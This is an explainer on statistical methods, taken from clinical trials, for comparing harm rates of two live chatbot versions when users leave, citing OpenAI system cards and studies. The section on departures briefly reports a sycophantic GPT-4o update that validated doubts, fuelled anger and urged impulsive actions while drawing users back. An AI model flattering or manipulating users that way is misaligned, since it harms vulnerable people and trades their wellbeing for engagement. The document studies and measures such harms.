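# Comparing the harm rates of two deployed AI model versions when harmed users leave

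## How departing users distort a comparison of two versions

Companies that run chatbots often serve two versions (fixed releases) of a model at the same time, the current one (version A) and a new one (version B), and compare how often each produces harmful outputs. Each version's users form one arm of the comparison. A harm is any output that a fixed measurement procedure, usually an automated classifier, labels harmful.

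Some people stop using the service during the comparison, a few of them because of what the chatbot did, and the later records cover only the people who remain. If version B drives away the users it would have harmed most, it will appear safer than it is. The same problem occurs in trials of medicines, where patients with side effects leave early, and most of the methods for dealing with it come from those trials.

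In November 2025, OpenAI published a comparison of this kind in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, the safety document for two new models. The comparison used A/B tests, in which different groups of live users get different versions. OpenAI measured undesired responses in three areas: mental health (signs of delusion, psychosis or mania), emotional reliance on the chatbot, and self-harm and suicide. It compared GPT-5.1 Instant, the conversational model, with the 3 October release of GPT-5 Instant. It compared GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons at more length, with GPT-5 Thinking.

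| Area | GPT-5.1 Instant against its predecessor | GPT-5.1 Thinking against its predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | Slightly better, low confidence | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance | Worse, low confidence | Better, high confidence |
| Self-harm and suicide | No difference, low confidence | Better, low confidence |

Only one of the six results had high statistical confidence. OpenAI explained that the error bars are wide because undesired responses are extremely rare and A/B tests are relatively small. It reported the direction of each difference but not the rates, the number of users, the length of the tests, or how many users stopped using ChatGPT during them.

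Some of the live results also disagreed with OpenAI's offline tests, which use deliberately difficult conversations. On those tests, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.883 for mental health against its predecessor's 0.944 (higher is better), and GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.785 for emotional reliance against its predecessor's 0.812. The disagreement could come from a change in who was still chatting or from the difference between hard test cases and everyday traffic. The published results are not enough to separate these two explanations.

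Sixteen days earlier, OpenAI had published much larger effects. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that undesired responses fell by 65% for mental health, 65% for self-harm and about 80% for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) identifies the releases before and after the change as those of 15 August and 3 October. OpenAI described no group that stayed on the August release over the same weeks, so the estimates appear to come from a before-and-after comparison, which includes the effects of everything else that changed in between. OpenAI was also rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models and adding reminders to take breaks.

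The mix of users may have changed too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that some people found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. If those people left, October's traffic included fewer emotionally attached users, which could have lowered the emotional-reliance rate somewhat without any change in the model's answers. OpenAI published no figures on departing users with the estimate, so the size of this effect is unknown.

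### Rates, censoring and competing events

Random assignment lets chance alone decide which version a user gets, for instance by a coin toss for each account. It removes the main weakness of a before-and-after comparison, because both groups use their versions during the same weeks.

A harm rate is the number of harms, or of harmed users, divided by some measure of use. Suppose 100 users receive 10,000 outputs over 250 active weeks (weeks in which a user sent at least one message), and 20 of the outputs, spread over 10 users, are harmful. The harm rate is then 0.2% of outputs, 10% of users, or 8 harms per 100 active weeks.

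Harm rates can differ widely between these units. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) studied 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Depending on the country, an automated judge rated 20.6% to 26.3% of the conversations high-risk, but 51.6% to 61.7% of the users had received at least one high-risk response. Departures also affect the units differently, because someone who quits after two weeks still counts as one user but adds no further outputs or active weeks. The right unit depends on the estimand, the exact quantity the comparison is meant to estimate.

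A hazard is the rate at which something happens at a given time among the people to whom it can still happen. If 500 users are active and unharmed at the start of week 3, and 5 of them are harmed that week, the hazard of a first harm in week 3 is 1%.

A user is censored when their record ends before any harm is seen and the analysis assumes that harm could still have come later. A four-week test censors every user who is still unharmed when it closes. The usual methods assume that the time of censoring is independent of the harm, possibly after allowing for recorded characteristics, as *Multiple imputation for cause-specific Cox models* sets out. That assumption holds for a closing date fixed in advance, but it probably fails when a user quits because the answers were becoming alarming.

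A competing event prevents the harm from occurring or being recorded. For example, a patient in a cancer trial who dies in a car accident can no longer relapse. Similarly, a chat service user who deletes their account in week 2 cannot receive harmful output in week 3.

### What a departure hides

Some users leave after a harm that the measurement procedure caught. For example, a user asks about a rash, the model recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the classifier flags the answer, and the user never comes back. A count of first harms still includes this one, but a count of all harms misses any later ones the user would have experienced by staying. A version whose users leave as soon as they are harmed will therefore show fewer harms per user than an equally harmful version whose users stay.

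Other users leave after a harm that nobody recorded, so their logs end without showing it. Harms are likely to be missed when the danger of a response depends on who is asking. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had responses scored again using what each user had revealed in earlier conversations. About one in four conversations that had looked safe in isolation turned out to be unsafe for that user. A classifier that reads one exchange at a time would label all of these safe.

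Some users leave before any harm occurs, because they noticed warning signs or because they use the service in riskier ways than most. For example, someone in distress might get two odd replies and quit a week before a conversation that would have gone badly. The harm that would have happened is missing from the data, and a better classifier cannot recover it because there is no output to classify. This is the clearest case of informative departure, which is departure statistically linked to the harm the user would have experienced by staying.

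In a randomized trial of mental-health chatbots, participants who left had started out more depressed and anxious than those who stayed. *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* reports that 51 of 285 participants left at the one-month follow-up, with significantly more departures in the chatbot group than in the control group. At the start of the trial, those who left averaged 9.57 on a depression questionnaire, against 7.03 for those who stayed, and 11.22 on an anxiety questionnaire, against 7.33. The researchers ran no exit survey, so nobody knows whether these people left because of something the chatbot wrote, because they expected it to get worse, or for reasons of their own.

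Harmful behaviour can also keep people on a service. In April 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI ran A/B tests of several candidate updates to its GPT-4o model, and users of one candidate, called HH inside the company, were more likely to come back daily. HH was also sycophantic. OpenAI released it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update's faults included validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. If the people most susceptible to such a version are the ones who stay, vulnerable users will make up an unusually large share of its users in later weeks, and the comparison will overstate its harm rather than understate it.

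### Why random assignment stops protecting the comparison

Apart from chance differences, random assignment makes the two arms alike on the first day in all traits, measured or not. The users still active in week 2 may differ systematically between arms, because the versions have influenced who stayed.

In a hypothetical example, two equally harmful versions each get 10,000 users, of whom 2,000 often raise risky subjects (high-exposure users) and 8,000 seldom do (low-exposure users). In any week, 10% of the high-exposure users and 1% of the low-exposure users are harmed, so each version has 280 harmed users in week 1, or 2.8%. Before week 2, version A loses 10% of each group for outside reasons. Version B loses the same 10% of its low-exposure users but 60% of its high-exposure users, who dislike how it handles their questions.

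| Week 2 | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| High-exposure users still active | 1,800 | 800 |
| Low-exposure users still active | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| Users who meet a harm | 180 + 72 = 252 | 80 + 72 = 152 |
| Share of active users harmed | 2.8% | 1.9% |

Version B now looks about a third safer, although any given user who stays runs the same risk under either version. Whether a user is active in week 2 depends on both the version and the user's exposure, so version and exposure become linked among active users. Low-exposure users make up 90% of those left in version B's arm, against 80% in version A's. Statisticians call such a shared effect a collider, and selecting people by a collider creates an association between its causes that did not exist before.

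*On Defense of the Hazard Ratio* (2023) makes this argument for survival in clinical trials. Comparing whole randomized groups stays valid at any date, but the patients still at risk at a later date are no longer exchangeable between groups. In the two-type example, the whole-group comparison for week 2 is 252 harmed users out of 10,000 with version A and 152 out of 10,000 with version B. Giving people version B does cause this difference, but only because users who would have been harmed had already left. Whether those avoided harms should count in version B's favour again depends on the estimand.

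The balance would erode even if nobody left, because an analysis of first harms drops each user after their first harm, and high-exposure users tend to be dropped soonest. *A DAG-based comparison of interventional effect underestimation* describes a trial with 1,800 patients per group, half low-risk and half high-risk, and a treatment that halves the odds of an event in both halves. In the control group, the risk of an event in the first period is one third for low-risk patients and two thirds for high-risk patients; in the treated group, it is one fifth and one half. After that period, high-risk patients make up 33% of the control patients who are still event-free but 38% of the treated ones. On these figures, the overall odds ratio moves from 0.54 in the first period to 0.58 in the second, so the treatment seems to weaken although its effect on each risk group has not changed. A chat service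 has both problems, since harms and departures each reduce the share of high-exposure users still in the analysis.

An ordinary amount of attrition can unbalance the arms of an online experiment. In *Good Question!* (2026), a field experiment on positive feedback to contributors, 32.8% of the control arm and 28.5% of the most heavily treated arm were missing from the final data, mainly because questions had been deleted. Unanswered questions were more likely to disappear. As a result, 20.7% of the remaining control questions already had an answer at the start, compared with 13.8% in the treated arm.

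### Published comparisons of live versions

No published study appears to have applied competing-risks methods, which analyse departure as an outcome alongside harm, to two chatbot versions serving live users. The closest is *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023), a study from the chat app company Chai. Lu and colleagues gave five chatbots to separate groups of new users and reported a safety score and 30-day retention for each. The least safe chatbot scored 45.7% for safety, and its retention was 27.6% above the baseline model's. The same chatbot with a filter for unsafe responses scored 62.2%, and its retention was 34.5% above the baseline. Both harm and departure differed between the groups, so their harm rates would need to be corrected for departures. Lu and colleagues used retention as a measure of enjoyment and did not examine whether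 it affected the safety scores.

Other studies address only part of the problem. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) compares randomly selected groups of new users, each using a different chatbot, but measures only retention and engagement. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) fits a hazard model to the time at which 36 students stopped using ChatGPT, but it doesn't measure harm or compare two versions. Each student's history also ended when they donated it, so a student who kept using ChatGPT afterwards appears to have quit. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) and *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) apply survival analysis to language models in scripted or simulated conversations, where no user can leave.

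Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared releases using donated health conversations and found that the high-risk rate rose steadily from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries. But they recruited people who were active users between December 2025 and February 2026. Anyone who had quit for good in 2023 because of GPT-3.5 was missing from the sample, which would make the older model look safer than it was. The questions people asked may also have changed over those three years, so the trend is weak evidence that the newer models give worse advice.

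OpenAI has kept checking its live tests but has published less detail than it did in November 2025. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a decline on offline self-harm tests but no increase in undesirable self-harm responses online. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) also reports no increase online in any of the three sensitive areas. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported a statistically significant fall in the offline self-harm score, from 0.967 to 0.901, and again no increase online. The company said it would investigate the disparity. A small live test can miss a real increase in a rare event, and if users in distress leave one arm of the test, that arm will show fewer bad responses to them. An outside reader cannot tell which explanation applies without error bars for the online checks and the number of users who left each arm, and OpenAI published neither.

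## Choose which difference in harm rates to estimate

Once some users leave, saying that version B is less harmful than version A can mean, for example, that fewer of the people assigned to B receive a harmful output, that fewer would if everyone stayed, or that harms are rarer per week of use. These are separate estimands, and the two versions can rank differently on each. The choice of estimand comes before the choice of statistical method because it determines how the analysis should treat a departure.

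Drug regulators agreed on a vocabulary for this choice in 2019, in an addendum to an International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) guideline. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the US edition as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). The addendum defines an intercurrent event as anything that happens after treatment starts and affects either the meaning or the existence of later measurements. A patient who stops taking a drug is one example, and a chat user who leaves is a close equivalent. The addendum describes five strategies for accounting for such events when defining an estimand: treatment policy, hypothetical, composite variable, while on treatment, and principal stratum.

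### Is a departure like a death or a lost record?

The FDA guidance separates outcomes that do not exist from outcomes that nobody recorded. A patient who has died has no blood pressure, while a patient who withdraws from a trial still has one that the researchers cannot see, so it is missing data. This distinction is hard to apply even in medicine. Fletcher, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, asked the ICH to clarify it after more than five years of putting the addendum into practice. They report that some practitioners class a mishandled laboratory sample as an intercurrent event, while others call it missing data.

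When a user leaves a chat service, whether their later outcome is missing or doesn't exist depends on the outcome being studied. Suppose it is a harmful output from the assigned version. A user who deletes their account for good has no later outcome, just as a patient who dies has none. If the user opens a second account that the company cannot link to the first, the outputs continue but are missing from the user's record. If the user switches to a competitor's chatbot, a company studying harm from its own model has nothing left to measure, while a health agency studying harm from any chatbot has missing data. If the outcome is the user's mental health three months later, it exists for almost everyone, and researchers can try to survey the people who left.

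Users who leave can come back, so an analyst needs to set a rule in advance for when a user counts as having left, such as four weeks without a message, and accept that a few of those users will return later.

*A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) shows that whether a user's departure counts as censoring depends on the estimand. If the estimand covers only harms that happen before users leave, a user who leaves unharmed has a known outcome of no harm, so the departure isn't censoring. If it also covers harms that would have happened if users had stayed, the departure is censoring, because that user's outcome is unknown from the day they leave.

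### Four answers from the same users

The two-type example shows how much the choice matters. In its full form, 20% of users are high-exposure, with a harm hazard of 0.08 a week, and 80% are low-exposure, with a hazard of 0.005. Each type's hazard is the same under both versions. Users leave at a rate of 0.05 a week, except for high-exposure users of version B, who leave at 0.30. The comparison lasts ten weeks and counts each user's first harm. An active user-week is a week of use before the user's first harm or departure.

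| Quantity after ten weeks | Version A | Version B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed before leaving (cumulative incidence) | 12.0% | 7.2% | −4.8 points |
| Harmed if nobody left | 14.9% | 14.9% | 0 |
| Harmed or left | 48.4% | 53.4% | +5.0 points |
| First harms per 100 active user-weeks | 1.65 | 1.08 | −0.57 |

Version B looks better, the same or worse, depending on the estimand, and sampling error plays no part in this.

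Let Y(B) = 1 if a user assigned to version B would experience a harm within ten weeks, before leaving, and let D(B) = 1 if they would leave within ten weeks without experiencing one. Define Y(A) and D(A) the same way for version A. Each user has values for both versions, but we observe only those for the version they were assigned.

**Total effect.** This is the difference in cumulative incidence:

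Pr(Y(B) = 1) − Pr(Y(A) = 1)

Stensrud, Young and colleagues (2019) explain its weakness in *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events* with an imaginary trial of 1,000 treated and 1,000 untreated men with prostate cancer. After three years, the cancer has killed 100 treated and 200 untreated men, but other causes have killed 150 treated and 50 untreated men. The treatment lowers the risk of dying of prostate cancer by 10 percentage points, possibly only because it kills some patients in another way first. Similarly, only 20.6% of high-exposure users are harmed before leaving with version B, compared with 44.8% with version A, because 77.2% leave unharmed, compared with 28.0% with version A.

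The total effect is still a real effect of choosing version B. A company can use it to estimate how many users in a given intake its model will harm, which a team planning for incidents needs to know. It is also the easiest effect to defend, because Young and colleagues show that random assignment alone identifies it as long as no records are lost. For a release decision, the company should report it together with the total effect on departure, Pr(D(B) = 1) − Pr(D(A) = 1). In the example, 46.2% of all users leave version B unharmed, compared with 36.4% for version A.

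**Controlled direct effect.** This is the difference in risk if nobody could leave:

Pr(Y(B, no departures) = 1) − Pr(Y(A, no departures) = 1)

In the example, 55.1% of high-exposure users and 4.9% of low-exposure users would experience a harm under either version, or 14.9% of all users. This difference is suited to decisions about people who will have little choice about staying, such as when a school or an employer is about to require the chatbot. It is also probably closest to what most people mean when they call one model safer than another.

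The controlled direct effect has a poor reputation in medicine. Stensrud and colleagues point out that nobody has proposed a way to prevent all deaths from causes other than prostate cancer, so no experiment could check an estimate of the effect. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, consider such effects of little practical interest for the same reason. The objection is weaker for a chat service, because some people cannot leave and a company could pay a random group to stay.

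"Nobody leaves" is still vague, however, because it doesn't specify why users stay. A user paid to continue may ask different questions from one whose employer requires it. The FDA guidance also says it may not be useful to ask what would have happened if patients who stopped because of an adverse reaction had continued, and a similar doubt applies to users who quit because of alarming answers.

*Inference for cumulative incidences and treatment effects in randomized controlled trials* (Deng, Han and Zhou, 2025) describes a milder hypothetical, in which treated patients have the intercurrent event at the control group's rate instead of never having it. For the chat service, each type of user would leave version B at the same rate as version A, and the risk would be 12.0% with both versions. A company would want this comparison if it expects to fix whatever is driving people away from B before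 launch.

**Composite effect.** Here either a harm or a departure counts as a bad outcome:

Pr(Y(B) = 1 or D(B) = 1) − Pr(Y(A) = 1 or D(A) = 1)

The FDA guidance gives the example of a patient who stops a drug because of toxicity, which investigators can count as another form of treatment failure. Evaluators of a crisis-support chatbot might count departures in the same way, because a user who leaves in distress has also lost the help. When the analysis counts only whichever of harm or departure comes first, the effect on this composite outcome is the sum of the total effects on harm and on departure, as Young and colleagues note. In this report's example, that is −4.8 plus 9.8, or 5.0 points.

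This measure mostly counts departures, which make up 75% of the bad outcomes with version A and 87% with version B. Many of those users left because they changed jobs or lost interest. A version that halved the harm rate could therefore score worse because of a small rise in ordinary departures. Counting only the departures that the version caused would help, if the company can identify them.

**Rate while active.** For each version, this is the expected number of first harms divided by the expected time at risk:

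E(Y(B)) / E(W(B)), compared with E(Y(A)) / E(W(A))

W is the number of weeks a user is active before a first harm, a departure or the end of the test. Version B's rate is 35% lower than version A's, although no user has a lower hazard with B. The gap comes entirely from the mix of users, because high-exposure users supply 15% of the active weeks with version A and 8% with version B. For this reason, Young and colleagues generally do not interpret differences between hazards as causal effects.

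The rate helps a moderation team plan for the number of first harms to expect per week of use from the current mix of users, but it is a poor basis for choosing between versions. The FDA guidance calls for particular care with such measures when the intercurrent event is more common under one treatment, and also recommends reporting the timing of those events.

### Users who would stay with either version

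Another approach compares the versions only among users whom neither would drive away:

Pr(Y(B) = 1 | D(A) = D(B) = 0) − Pr(Y(A) = 1 | D(A) = D(B) = 0)

The vertical bar means "among users for whom". Medical researchers call this quantity the survivor average causal effect. It might interest a company that cares mainly about its loyal users.

The weekly hazards in the two-type example don't determine who these users are. Suppose each user's first harm would come at the same moment with either version, and nobody would leave later with version B than with version A. Then the group is 54% of users, and 13.4% of them are harmed with either version. If a user's departure times under A and B are instead unrelated within each type, the group is 34% of users, and 17.9% of them are harmed, again with either version. No experiment can distinguish these cases, because nobody can observe the same user's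 departure under both versions. Hernán and colleagues make the related objection that a decision maker cannot directly use an effect in a group whose members nobody can identify.

Estimating the effect takes strong assumptions. Deng and colleagues use one that holds if the intercurrent event (here, leaving) and the outcome (harm) have no common cause. With it, they divide each arm's cumulative incidence by the share of users who did not leave first. The assumption fails in the two-type example because exposure affects both harm and departure. There, the calculation gives 18.9% for version A and 13.4% for version B, an advantage of 5.5 points for B, although the true difference is zero.

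Piccininni and Stensrud (2026) show in *Effects Conditional on Post-Treatment Events Generated by Independent Mechanisms* that comparing only the users who stayed is still valid when the treatment causes departures through a mechanism unrelated to the outcome's other causes. The chance of staying is then a factor that depends only on the treatment multiplied by one that depends only on the user, so the users who stay have the same mix of traits in both arms.

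Their example is a trial of nicotine patches and e-cigarettes for pregnant smokers. After four weeks, 22.5% of the patch group and 39.9% of the e-cigarette group were using the product they were given. If skin irritation explains the gap, and a tendency to get irritated skin is unrelated to anything else that affects quitting smoking, comparing only the women who kept using their product estimates the effect of a patch that does not irritate. The trial's investigators did not interpret this comparison causally, possibly because they thought that early success in cutting down on smoking also affected who kept using their product.

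A billing fault that closed a random fifth of version B's accounts would meet the condition, but the two-type example does not. Setting harms aside, about 61% of each type would stay with version A for ten weeks, while about 61% of low-exposure users and 5% of high-exposure users would stay with version B. Departures over the content of answers will usually follow the same pattern, because the users who object to answers on a subject are often those who ask about it.

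### What the guideline calls these differences

Several of the differences fit the addendum's strategies easily. The composite effect uses the composite variable strategy, the controlled direct effect uses one of many possible hypothetical strategies, and the effect among users who would stay with either version uses the principal stratum strategy. The treatment policy strategy uses each person's outcome regardless of the intercurrent event. The FDA guidance says that this generally cannot work for terminal events, because no later outcome exists. The treatment policy strategy would suit a survey of users' mental health after three months, but not a count of harmful outputs from a service they have left.

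Specialists disagree about the total effect. Deng and colleagues place cumulative incidence under the while-on-treatment strategy. Fang and Jin (2025), in *Estimand framework and intercurrent events handling for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes*, argue that this strategy does not apply to the time until an event, and they add a sixth strategy, competing risk, to cover cumulative incidence. Hernán and colleagues regard "while on treatment" as an instruction about which data to use, and therefore not an estimand. They say that when the event is death, the strategy amounts to the controlled direct effect, which is the effect treatment would have if nobody could die.

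A company that reported a "while on treatment" comparison could therefore mean 12.0% against 7.2%, 14.9% against 14.9%, or 1.65 against 1.08. Fletcher and colleagues describe strong and often opposing views on this subject within trial teams, and have asked the ICH for guidance. Until the ICH provides it, a company should publish the formula it used along with the strategy's name.

### Separating the harm from the departures

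An engineer cannot learn from any of these estimands why version B has fewer harms. *Estimation of separable direct and indirect effects in continuous time* (2020) describes two scientists in a similar position. They could identify how a treatment changed the incidence of kidney events and deaths, but could not agree on whether it protected the kidneys or merely changed who lived long enough to have a kidney event.

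Stensrud and colleagues proposed separable effects to settle such arguments. They imagine splitting the treatment into one component that acts on the outcome and another that acts on the competing event. For a chat service, write Y(h, d) for a user's outcome when the harm component comes from version h and the departure component from version d. The separable direct effect changes only the harm component:

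Pr(Y(B, d) = 1) − Pr(Y(A, d) = 1), with d fixed at A or at B

The separable indirect effect is the effect of changing only the departure component. The total effect is the sum of the direct effect with d fixed at B and the indirect effect with h fixed at A. In the two-type example, the harm hazards are the same under A and B, so the direct effect is zero and the indirect effect is the whole −4.8 points. An engineer would conclude that B's answers are no safer than A's and that the apparent gain comes from losing users.

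The separable direct effect resembles the controlled direct effect, and analysts sometimes treat them as the same. *Illustrating implications of misaligned causal questions and statistics* (Kawahara, McGrath and Young, 2025) compares the two across a wide range of artificial scenarios. When the competing event was common, they could differ substantially in size, even where the data were sufficient to identify both. They sometimes had opposite signs, but only when both were near zero. When the competing event was rare, the difference was negligible. Here the competing event is a user leaving the chat service, which is usually not rare, so the distinction matters.

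A small change to the two-type example reverses the sign. Suppose version B lowers the harm hazard from 0.08 to 0.06 for high-exposure users but raises it from 0.005 to 0.007 for low-exposure users.

| Difference in ten-week risk | Harm hazards of A | Harm hazards of B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves (controlled direct effect) | 14.9% | 14.4% | −0.5 points |
| Users leave as with A (separable direct effect) | 12.0% | 11.5% | −0.5 points |
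| Users leave as with B (separable direct effect) | 7.2% | 7.5% | +0.3 points |

If everyone stays, the gain for high-exposure users outweighs the loss for low-exposure users. If high-exposure users leave as quickly as they do with version B, most leave before they can benefit, and the loss for low-exposure users outweighs the gain. The result depends on which version's departure pattern the company expects after launch, so a report of a separable direct effect has to state which pattern it holds fixed.

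Kawahara and colleagues also reanalysed a trial of high-dose estrogen for prostate cancer, with 125 treated patients and 127 on placebo. Estimates of the separable and controlled direct effects were similar up to 24 months, after which the controlled direct effect became more extreme. Its confidence intervals were wider even when the estimates agreed. In their artificial scenarios, an unmeasured trait that influenced both events generally distorted the controlled direct effect more than the separable one. One likely reason is that a separable direct effect compares two risks, one of which is the observed risk in one arm of the trial. They caution that this result may not hold in every setting.

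### Can a model version be split in two?

Separable effects are useful only if a split like this is possible. Stensrud and colleagues give an easy case and a hard one. The estrogen in the prostate cancer trial is thought to slow the cancer by suppressing testosterone and to increase deaths from heart disease by promoting blood clotting. Other treatments suppress testosterone without that added cardiovascular risk, so it is easy to imagine a drug with only the first component. Statins are the harder case because they may protect against both dementia and death by lowering cholesterol. To separate the two effects, Stensrud and colleagues had to imagine a surgical implant that diverts cholesterol around the small vessels of the brain.

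Some model releases are easier to split into components than drugs are. Suppose version B combines a retrained model with slower servers, and users leave because of the slow responses. The company could serve the old and new models at both speeds, giving four arms. Such a trial is only hypothetical for most drugs, but a chat service could run it as an ordinary A/B test, which would measure all four risks directly.

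With only the two original arms, the analysis needs two further conditions. Among active, unharmed users with the same recorded traits, the departure component must not affect the hazard of harm, and the harm component must not affect the hazard of departure. The recorded traits must include exposure, because an unmeasured common cause of harm and departure violates both conditions. Even slow servers might violate the first condition if people who wait longer for answers ask fewer questions.

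Changes to the answers themselves are more like statins. One feature affects both harm and whether users stay, and it is hard to describe a version that has one effect without the other. In the sycophantic GPT-4o update, the flattery that probably drew users back was also the harm. A stricter safety filter's refusals can block dangerous answers and also annoy the people who asked for them.

Users may also leave because of warning signs. If a retrained model's odd replies make someone quit before they receive a harmful one, the harm component has directly caused the departure, which the second condition forbids. The odd replies might also change the user's mood or trust, and so affect both what they ask next and whether they stay. *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (2020) explains that separable effects can be read as direct and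 indirect effects when neither component affects a common cause of the two events. Over ten weeks of conversation, a chatbot's answers could easily affect such a common cause.

A company can therefore use separable effects for changes in speed, price or usage limits, preferably in a trial with four arms. When retraining has changed a model's content, tone and refusals together, the company is unlikely to be able to convincingly separate the changes that affect harm from those that affect departure. The total effects on harm and on departure are then the most reliable results to report. The company can also report a controlled direct effect if it says what would keep people from leaving.

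## Sort departures by whether the model caused them

Some trials handle departures according to their cause. Counting every departure in a composite outcome would mostly measure ordinary turnover, and counting none would ignore the people a version drives away. A departure is treatment-related if the assigned version caused it, for instance through a harmful answer or a refusal, and treatment-unrelated if it had an outside cause, such as a change of job or the end of a school term.

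### How trials separate the causes

*Nonparametric Inference of Adverse Events Under Dependent Censoring* (Nishikawa, Tango and Ogawa, 2006) proposes a cautious form of this sorting for side effects in long drug trials. The method censors a patient's record only when it clearly ended for a reason unrelated to the patient's risk of the side effect. It treats every other dropout before the side effect as a competing event, which avoids assuming that doubtful dropouts were independent of the side effect. In a chat comparison, the clear cases would be users still active on the closing date, including those who joined late and so have short records. However, the method estimates cumulative incidence, so a version that drives users away early still appears safer.

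*Estimating treatment effects with competing intercurrent events in randomized controlled trials* (Lu, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses the cause of each intercurrent event to decide how to count it. The paper reanalyses two trials of the drug baricitinib for lupus, an autoimmune disease. Of 1,535 patients, 429 had an intercurrent event that left them without a measured response at week 52. Patients who stopped because of side effects, or because the drug wasn't working, counted as treatment failures (the composite variable strategy). For patients who stopped because they moved away or because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the analysis estimated what would have happened without the interruption (a hypothetical strategy). Lu and colleagues argue that it would be wrong to count moving house as a treatment failure, and that imagining a drug without its side effects is of little clinical interest.

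Let Y = 1 if a patient would respond by week 52, and let T be the week in which a treatment-related event would occur. The estimand is

E[Y(drug) × 1{T(drug) > 52}] − E[Y(placebo) × 1{T(placebo) > 52}]

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 if it doesn't. A patient therefore scores 1 only by responding and also reaching week 52 without a treatment-related event.

A move in week 20 hides more than the response at week 52. The same patient might have stopped in week 30 because of side effects, and nobody can observe whether that would have happened. An analyst who fills in only the missing response assumes that the patient would have stayed on the drug to the end. Lu and colleagues instead estimate two quantities for patients with the same starting traits and multiply them:

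(share who respond, among those with no event of either kind) × (chance of no treatment-related event by week 52)

The average of this product over all patients gives each arm's result. Besides random assignment, the calculation needs two assumptions:

- Among patients with the same treatment and the same recorded starting traits, the timing of an unrelated event is independent of both the response and the timing of a related event.
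- Every kind of patient has some chance of reaching week 52 without an unrelated event.

The same calculation works for the two-type example if a good outcome means ten weeks with neither a harm nor a treatment-related departure. High-exposure users leave version B at a rate of 0.30 a week, of which 0.25 is treatment-related and the usual 0.05 is unrelated. Over ten weeks, a high-exposure user of version B has an 8.2% chance of avoiding a treatment-related departure and a 44.9% chance of avoiding harm. The chance of a good outcome is therefore 3.7%, compared with 95.1% for a low-exposure user. Weighted by group size, 23.2% of version B's users would have a bad outcome, compared with 14.9% of version A's.

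Version B, which looked 4.8 points better on cumulative incidence, now looks 8.2 points worse. Its 23.2% total consists of 8.6% of users who would be harmed first and 14.6% whom it would drive away first. A company should publish the two parts separately, because the total gives them equal weight. A patient who stops a drug because of side effects loses the treatment, but a user who leaves over a refusal may find the answer elsewhere.

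### What to do when nobody knows the reason

In the lupus trials, Lu and colleagues classified the events by reading comments the clinics recorded. They counted a withdrawal as treatment-related when the reason for it was unclear, which they describe as the conservative choice. They classed 82.6% of the events in one trial and 84.4% in the other as treatment-related.

They also analysed the trials without sorting to see how much it mattered. With sorting, the share of patients who responded in one trial was 12.0 percentage points higher on the larger dose than on placebo. The difference fell to 9.3 points when every event counted as a failure, and to 7.3 points, which was no longer statistically significant, when the analysis treated every event as unrelated. In the other trial, the three estimates were −0.2, −0.8 and +4.4 points, none of them significant.

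Counting unclear cases as related may work less well for a chat service, where ordinary turnover is probably a larger share of departures. Suppose that half of the unrelated departures in the two-type example have no recorded reason and the company counts them as related. The share of users with a bad outcome rises to 33.7% for version A and 40.2% for version B. The rule looks strict towards both versions, but it makes version B, the worse one, look better relative to version A. The gap shrinks from 8.2 percentage points to 6.4, and version B's rate is now 19% above version A's, compared with 55% before.

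In *Modelling variable dropout in randomised controlled trials with longitudinal outcomes*, Kolamunnage-Dona, Powell and Williamson (2016) tested two rules for handling departures with unknown reasons. They used data from the MAGNETIC trial, which compared inhaled magnesium with placebo in children with severe asthma. Of 502 children, 100 left before the last measurement, four hours after the start. Fifteen left because they were improving, 4 because they were getting worse, 61 for reasons unlikely to be related to their health, and 20 for unknown or unclear reasons. The chief investigator, who did not know which treatment each child had received, decided which reasons were unlikely to be related to health.

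One rule split the 20 unexplained departures at random between improving and worsening. The other, which the researchers called the worst case, counted all 20 as worsening. The estimated benefit of magnesium was almost the same under both rules, at 0.165 and 0.163 points on a severity scale from 0 to 9. It was 0.193 points in a model that treated all departures alike. The choice of rule made little difference partly because only 4% of the children left without explanation. Most people who stop using a chatbot probably never say why, so the choice could matter far more for chatbots.

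The harshest test of version B counts its unexplained departures as related to the model and version A's as unrelated. This is a harsher test of the difference between the versions than counting every unexplained departure in both arms as worsening. Each departure the company can explain narrows the range between the harshest and most favourable results for version B.

People who leave a trial for unknown reasons can also differ between groups. In the magnesium group, these children had milder asthma than those who completed the trial, while in the placebo group they had more severe asthma. Any single rule for handling unexplained departures would have misdescribed at least one group.

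Even among departures attributed to outside causes, 41 were in the magnesium group and 20 in the placebo group. Random assignment should make such departures about equally common in both groups, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. Kolamunnage-Dona and colleagues considered these departures random because the children's scores resembled those of children who completed the trial. The imbalance still suggests that magnesium influenced some of the departures, perhaps indirectly.

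A chat company can run the same check by comparing the rate of supposedly unrelated departures per active week between versions. A clear imbalance means the version affected either the departures or how staff labelled them. Equal rates are weaker evidence, because equal errors in both versions would also produce them.

### How mislabelling changes the result

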